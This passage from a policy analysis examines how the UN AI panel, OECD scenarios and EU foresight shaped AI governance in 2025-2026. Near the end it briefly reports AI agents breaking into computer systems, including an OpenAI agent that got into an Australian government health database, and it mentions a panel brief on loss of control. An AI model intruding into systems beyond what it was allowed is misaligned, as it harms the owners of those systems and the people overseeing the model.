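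None of the four areas of convergence is a prohibition, and most governments could sign these statements without changing what they do. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil-society groups had wanted the summary to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that applies lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse.

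Delegations also agreed less on human rights than the summary suggests. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, compares their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither Türkiye nor Japan mentioned human rights. Omitting a subject from a short speech does not imply opposition to it, and Japan accepts human rights language elsewhere. But these omissions gave the co-chairs little basis for inferring convergence.

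Governments and other participants also arrived with different priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing and meeting summary from the Brookings Institution, reports that the consultations before Geneva drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. This makes the panel's warning of catastrophe less likely to set the agenda, since governments decide what the UN does next.

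The panel had some effect on the conversation. Several participants in the Brookings discussion, two weeks after Geneva, thought its report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. Others found the talks abstract. These are anonymous impressions, and stronger evidence is hard to look for because the panel makes no recommendations that a government could adopt. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* reports that Bengio told journalists recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. He may well be right, but without recommendations the panel's influence will be difficult to trace even if it is considerable.

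### Would governments have created the panel anyway?

UN officials credit the Advisory Body for the panel's creation. Minkara, on a page of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the "direct product" of the body's recommendation. Guterres told the panel's first meeting that it did not "start from zero", according to Digital Watch's *Guterres convenes global UN panel of 40 experts to assess AI risks*. Both speak for the organisation that set up the Advisory Body, so their statements alone do not establish that its recommendation led to the panel.

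Diplomats could not have rewritten the Compact in the three days after the Advisory Body's final report appeared, so the report cannot have shaped the text. But the Compact refers by name to the body's recommendations on a global fund, so the negotiators already knew of them, presumably from the interim report of December 2023 and the body's many consultations. The body probably had more influence through ten months of contact with governments than through the final report that people now cite.

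Summit diplomacy is a rival explanation. At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments backed an international scientific report on advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. The Advisory Body had first met only days before and had not yet made any recommendations, so an international assessment of AI science would have existed without it.

National interests provide another explanation for AI's place on the UN's agenda, since the United States and China each had a reason to want it there regardless of what 39 experts advised. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first AI resolution, which the United States led and 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored. A Chinese-led resolution on access to AI followed a few months later. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, which carries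 Associated Press reporting, presents the two resolutions as a sign that both rivals were determined to shape the technology's future.

Neither the Bletchley process nor the 2024 resolutions account for the particular body that governments created, because the Bletchley process had no General Assembly mandate and the resolutions set up no panel. Without the Advisory Body, developing countries might still have demanded a UN assessment, but it would probably have come later and might have been an annex to another organisation's report. The Advisory Body's recommendation was probably decisive for the panel's timing and its place within the UN, but probably not for the idea that governments needed a shared account of the science.

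### The OECD's scenarios in other people's work

The best evidence of the OECD's influence on governments is that the Global Strategy Group used the Expert Group's scenarios in October 2024. Michael Schönstein, who called them a key input, co-chaired the Expert Group and so had an interest in presenting them as influential. His claim is believable because the scenarios closely match the meeting's subject. But discussing four futures for a day does not mean officials adopted anything, and Schönstein does not link the discussion to a later decision.

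The group's list of policy priorities, which ranked red lines on harmful uses second, had a similarly limited effect. On the day the OECD published it in November 2024, members heard a proposal for a 2025 project to identify technically and politically feasible red lines in high-risk industries (the OECD summarises the discussion). The priority had at least reached the planning of new work, but one expert pointed out that the EU's own prohibitions, which had become law before the OECD's experts finished their ranking, would begin to apply in February 2025.

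The OECD states on its page for the paper on scenarios of AI progress to 2030 that the work "contributed empirical foresight to the safety assessment" in the International AI Safety Report 2026. That would make the paper part of the evidence behind the most prominent international assessment of AI risks. The OECD does not specify whether the contribution was the four scenarios, the capability ratings or the figures for task length. The distinction matters because the range of scenarios shows that experts cannot rule any of the four out, while METR's tests soon overtook the extrapolated figures.

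The Safety Report also influenced the OECD's work. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the report, presented a draft of its first edition to the Expert Group at that November 2024 meeting. The draft found that experts disagree about some risks mainly because they expect AI capabilities to advance at different speeds, which may have encouraged members to ask for capability scenarios later in the meeting. Bengio then gave an interview for the resulting paper, which contributed to his next report. It is sensible for people who know the evidence to talk to one another, but agreement between the OECD and the Safety Report is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups would be.

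The members' request is also the clearest case of the Expert Group changing a decision, though that decision was the OECD's own choice of what to study next.

National governments' use of the scenarios is harder to establish. The nine delegations thanked in the trajectories paper had commented on the text, which shows interest but not use. Some governments have drawn on the Safety Report itself. Tanner and colleagues mention California's SB 53, a 2025 law that draws partly on the Safety Report and requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Participants in the Brookings discussion also said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. None of this influence can have come from the OECD's scenarios, because California passed its law before they were published and the three categories were already in the draft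 that Bengio presented in 2024.

A ministry that used the OECD's trajectories in its planning might publish a comparison of what a training budget or a power station would be worth if AI progress stalled and if it accelerated. That would be much stronger evidence of use than a footnote citing the OECD in a national strategy.

### Europe's plans and the Commission's own foresight

The Commission has more control over how its foresight is used because it both orders the studies and writes the plans. Three plans matter most for AI. The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 is mainly about computing power, data and skills. The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 encourages companies and public services to use AI. The third, proposed in July 2025, is the Commission's next research programme, for 2028 to 2034.

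Two of the reports were published too late to influence some of the plans. The Joint Research Centre launched its outlook on generative AI in June 2025, two months after the Action Plan, and the final report on AI futures to 2040 came out in May 2026, after all three plans. Earlier drafts could still have had an influence, because Commission staff had contributed to both the scenario sprint and the outlook. An official who helped write the Apply AI Strategy could easily have read a draft of either.

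The final report's priorities include competitiveness through wider use of AI, which was already the purpose of the Apply AI Strategy seven months earlier. The foresight may have influenced the policy, but it is at least as likely that the researchers knew what the Commission was trying to do and wrote something it could use.

The Commission's political statements on AGI went further than most of its foresight work. The Centre for Future Generations quotes the Action Plan's expectation that the next generation of frontier models could bring a leap towards AGI "capable of tackling highly complex and diverse tasks". In a 2025 speech about the EU budget, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that when the current budget was negotiated, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said.

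The "next year" date has no obvious source in the scenario sprint, which looked ahead to 2040, or in the Joint Research Centre's outlook. It is much closer to what the heads of AI companies were predicting at the time. If it came from them, company announcements changed the Commission's expectations faster than its own researchers did. That is uncomfortable for a foresight service, because companies that need investors have a reason to promise rapid progress, although they may still have been right.

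### The case for an AGI preparedness report

The Centre for Future Generations and its partners conclude that Europe is underprepared for the prospect von der Leyen raised. RAND Europe first published their paper in December 2025, and the May 2026 version has essentially the same content, so its later date does not mean newer evidence. The Centre and its partners reviewed about 300 publications and judged preparedness by whether governments can follow what the leading developers are doing, how strong Europe's position in the AI industry is, and whether its current strategies would hold up.

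They find weaknesses in all three. Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the UN panel reports, these companies' systems can handle tasks only about one-eighth to one-half as long as the leaders' systems can. The paper describes EU strategies as increasingly ambitious but too poorly integrated to deal with AGI. It argues that, on the present course, Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign systems and economic and strategic marginalisation.

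The paper calls for a preparedness report modelled on Draghi's, rather than proposing a full programme of action itself. The report would examine how Europe could gain from AGI while remaining sovereign, how its institutions and societies could prepare for rapid change, and how it could contribute to international stability.

The paper recommends another report, to be ordered personally by the President. This would be useful because the existing work is scattered across a research centre, a parliamentary unit and several contractors, none of which can make a commissioner respond. A report ordered by the President would be harder to ignore. The paper's central claim is only that AGI is plausible and important enough to plan for, and it does not predict AGI by a particular date. Its review of the evidence stopped in November 2025, and software results from 2026 have since strengthened the claim.

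The more serious objection is timing. Draghi's report took about a year, so if von der Leyen ordered an AGI report in January 2027, it would arrive in early 2028, just as the EU's next seven-year budget began. Governments would already have divided up most of the money, including research funding. The report could still affect laws and how officials spend the flexible parts of the budget, but it would be too late for the largest decision it was meant to inform. An interim paper within three or four months, while governments were still negotiating, would probably be more useful than a thorough report afterwards.

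Governments took up the Advisory Body's ideas because it was talking to them during negotiations that had a fixed end date. It also suggested a stronger agency later if risks became more acute, but that suggestion had no such deadline, and governments have not acted on it.

### A forum is easier to create than a change in conduct

By the summer of 2026, a government interested in AI had no shortage of meetings to attend.

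| Meeting in 2026 | Who took part | Main result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, Évian, June | Leaders of seven large economies, with AI executives | Commitments on children's safety online |
| Pax Silica summit, Washington, June | The United States and its technology partners | A pro-growth statement by 35 countries |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July | 163 delegations | A co-chairs' summary |
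| World AI Conference, Shanghai, July | China and invited partners | 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization |
| Security Council briefing, New York, September | The Council's members | A first meeting on the safety risks of advanced AI |

Creating a forum counts as adopting a recommendation, but it is weak evidence that companies have changed how they train and release models. The decisions that most directly affected developers that summer came from elsewhere. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order under which companies may voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. Both decisions followed domestic timetables, as much of AI policy does. The UN panel had not yet reported when Trump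 signed, and the EU had been negotiating its delay for months, so neither decision shows that governments read the panel's warning and ignored it.

Companies' products and accidents probably explain more of the rise in attention to AI than any report does. Five delegations mentioned AI in the General Assembly's annual debate in 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. In September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Security Council held its briefing on 23 September, two days after the panel published its brief on loss of control. The brief may have helped ministers understand the danger, but it was a response to the break-in at Hugging Face. On the day of the briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database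 of health statistics. France, which chaired the Council that month, could have justified a meeting by pointing to incidents like these, without a scientific panel.

The incidents also led to one of the few agreements about conduct, a narrow deal on AI incidents that the United States and China reached that September. The Advisory Body had proposed something similar in 2024, but as a voluntary exchange among all governments. The idea may have reached the two governments indirectly. A simpler explanation is that both had watched AI agents break into computer systems and wanted a way to find out quickly whether the other side was responsible. At the Security Council, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", so the United States evidently saw no contradiction between the deal and its opposition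 to a larger role for the UN.

The UN may have a better chance of changing conduct on access to AI. EJIL: Talk! identifies access to AI and the ability to govern it as the one recurring theme in Geneva that could produce actual commitments. Promises of computing time, training places or money are easy to count and suit a body whose members are mostly developing countries. Governments meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, which participants in the Brookings discussion said is the last session for which the dialogue currently has a mandate. In November, Zambia abstained on the Russian draft because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in it.
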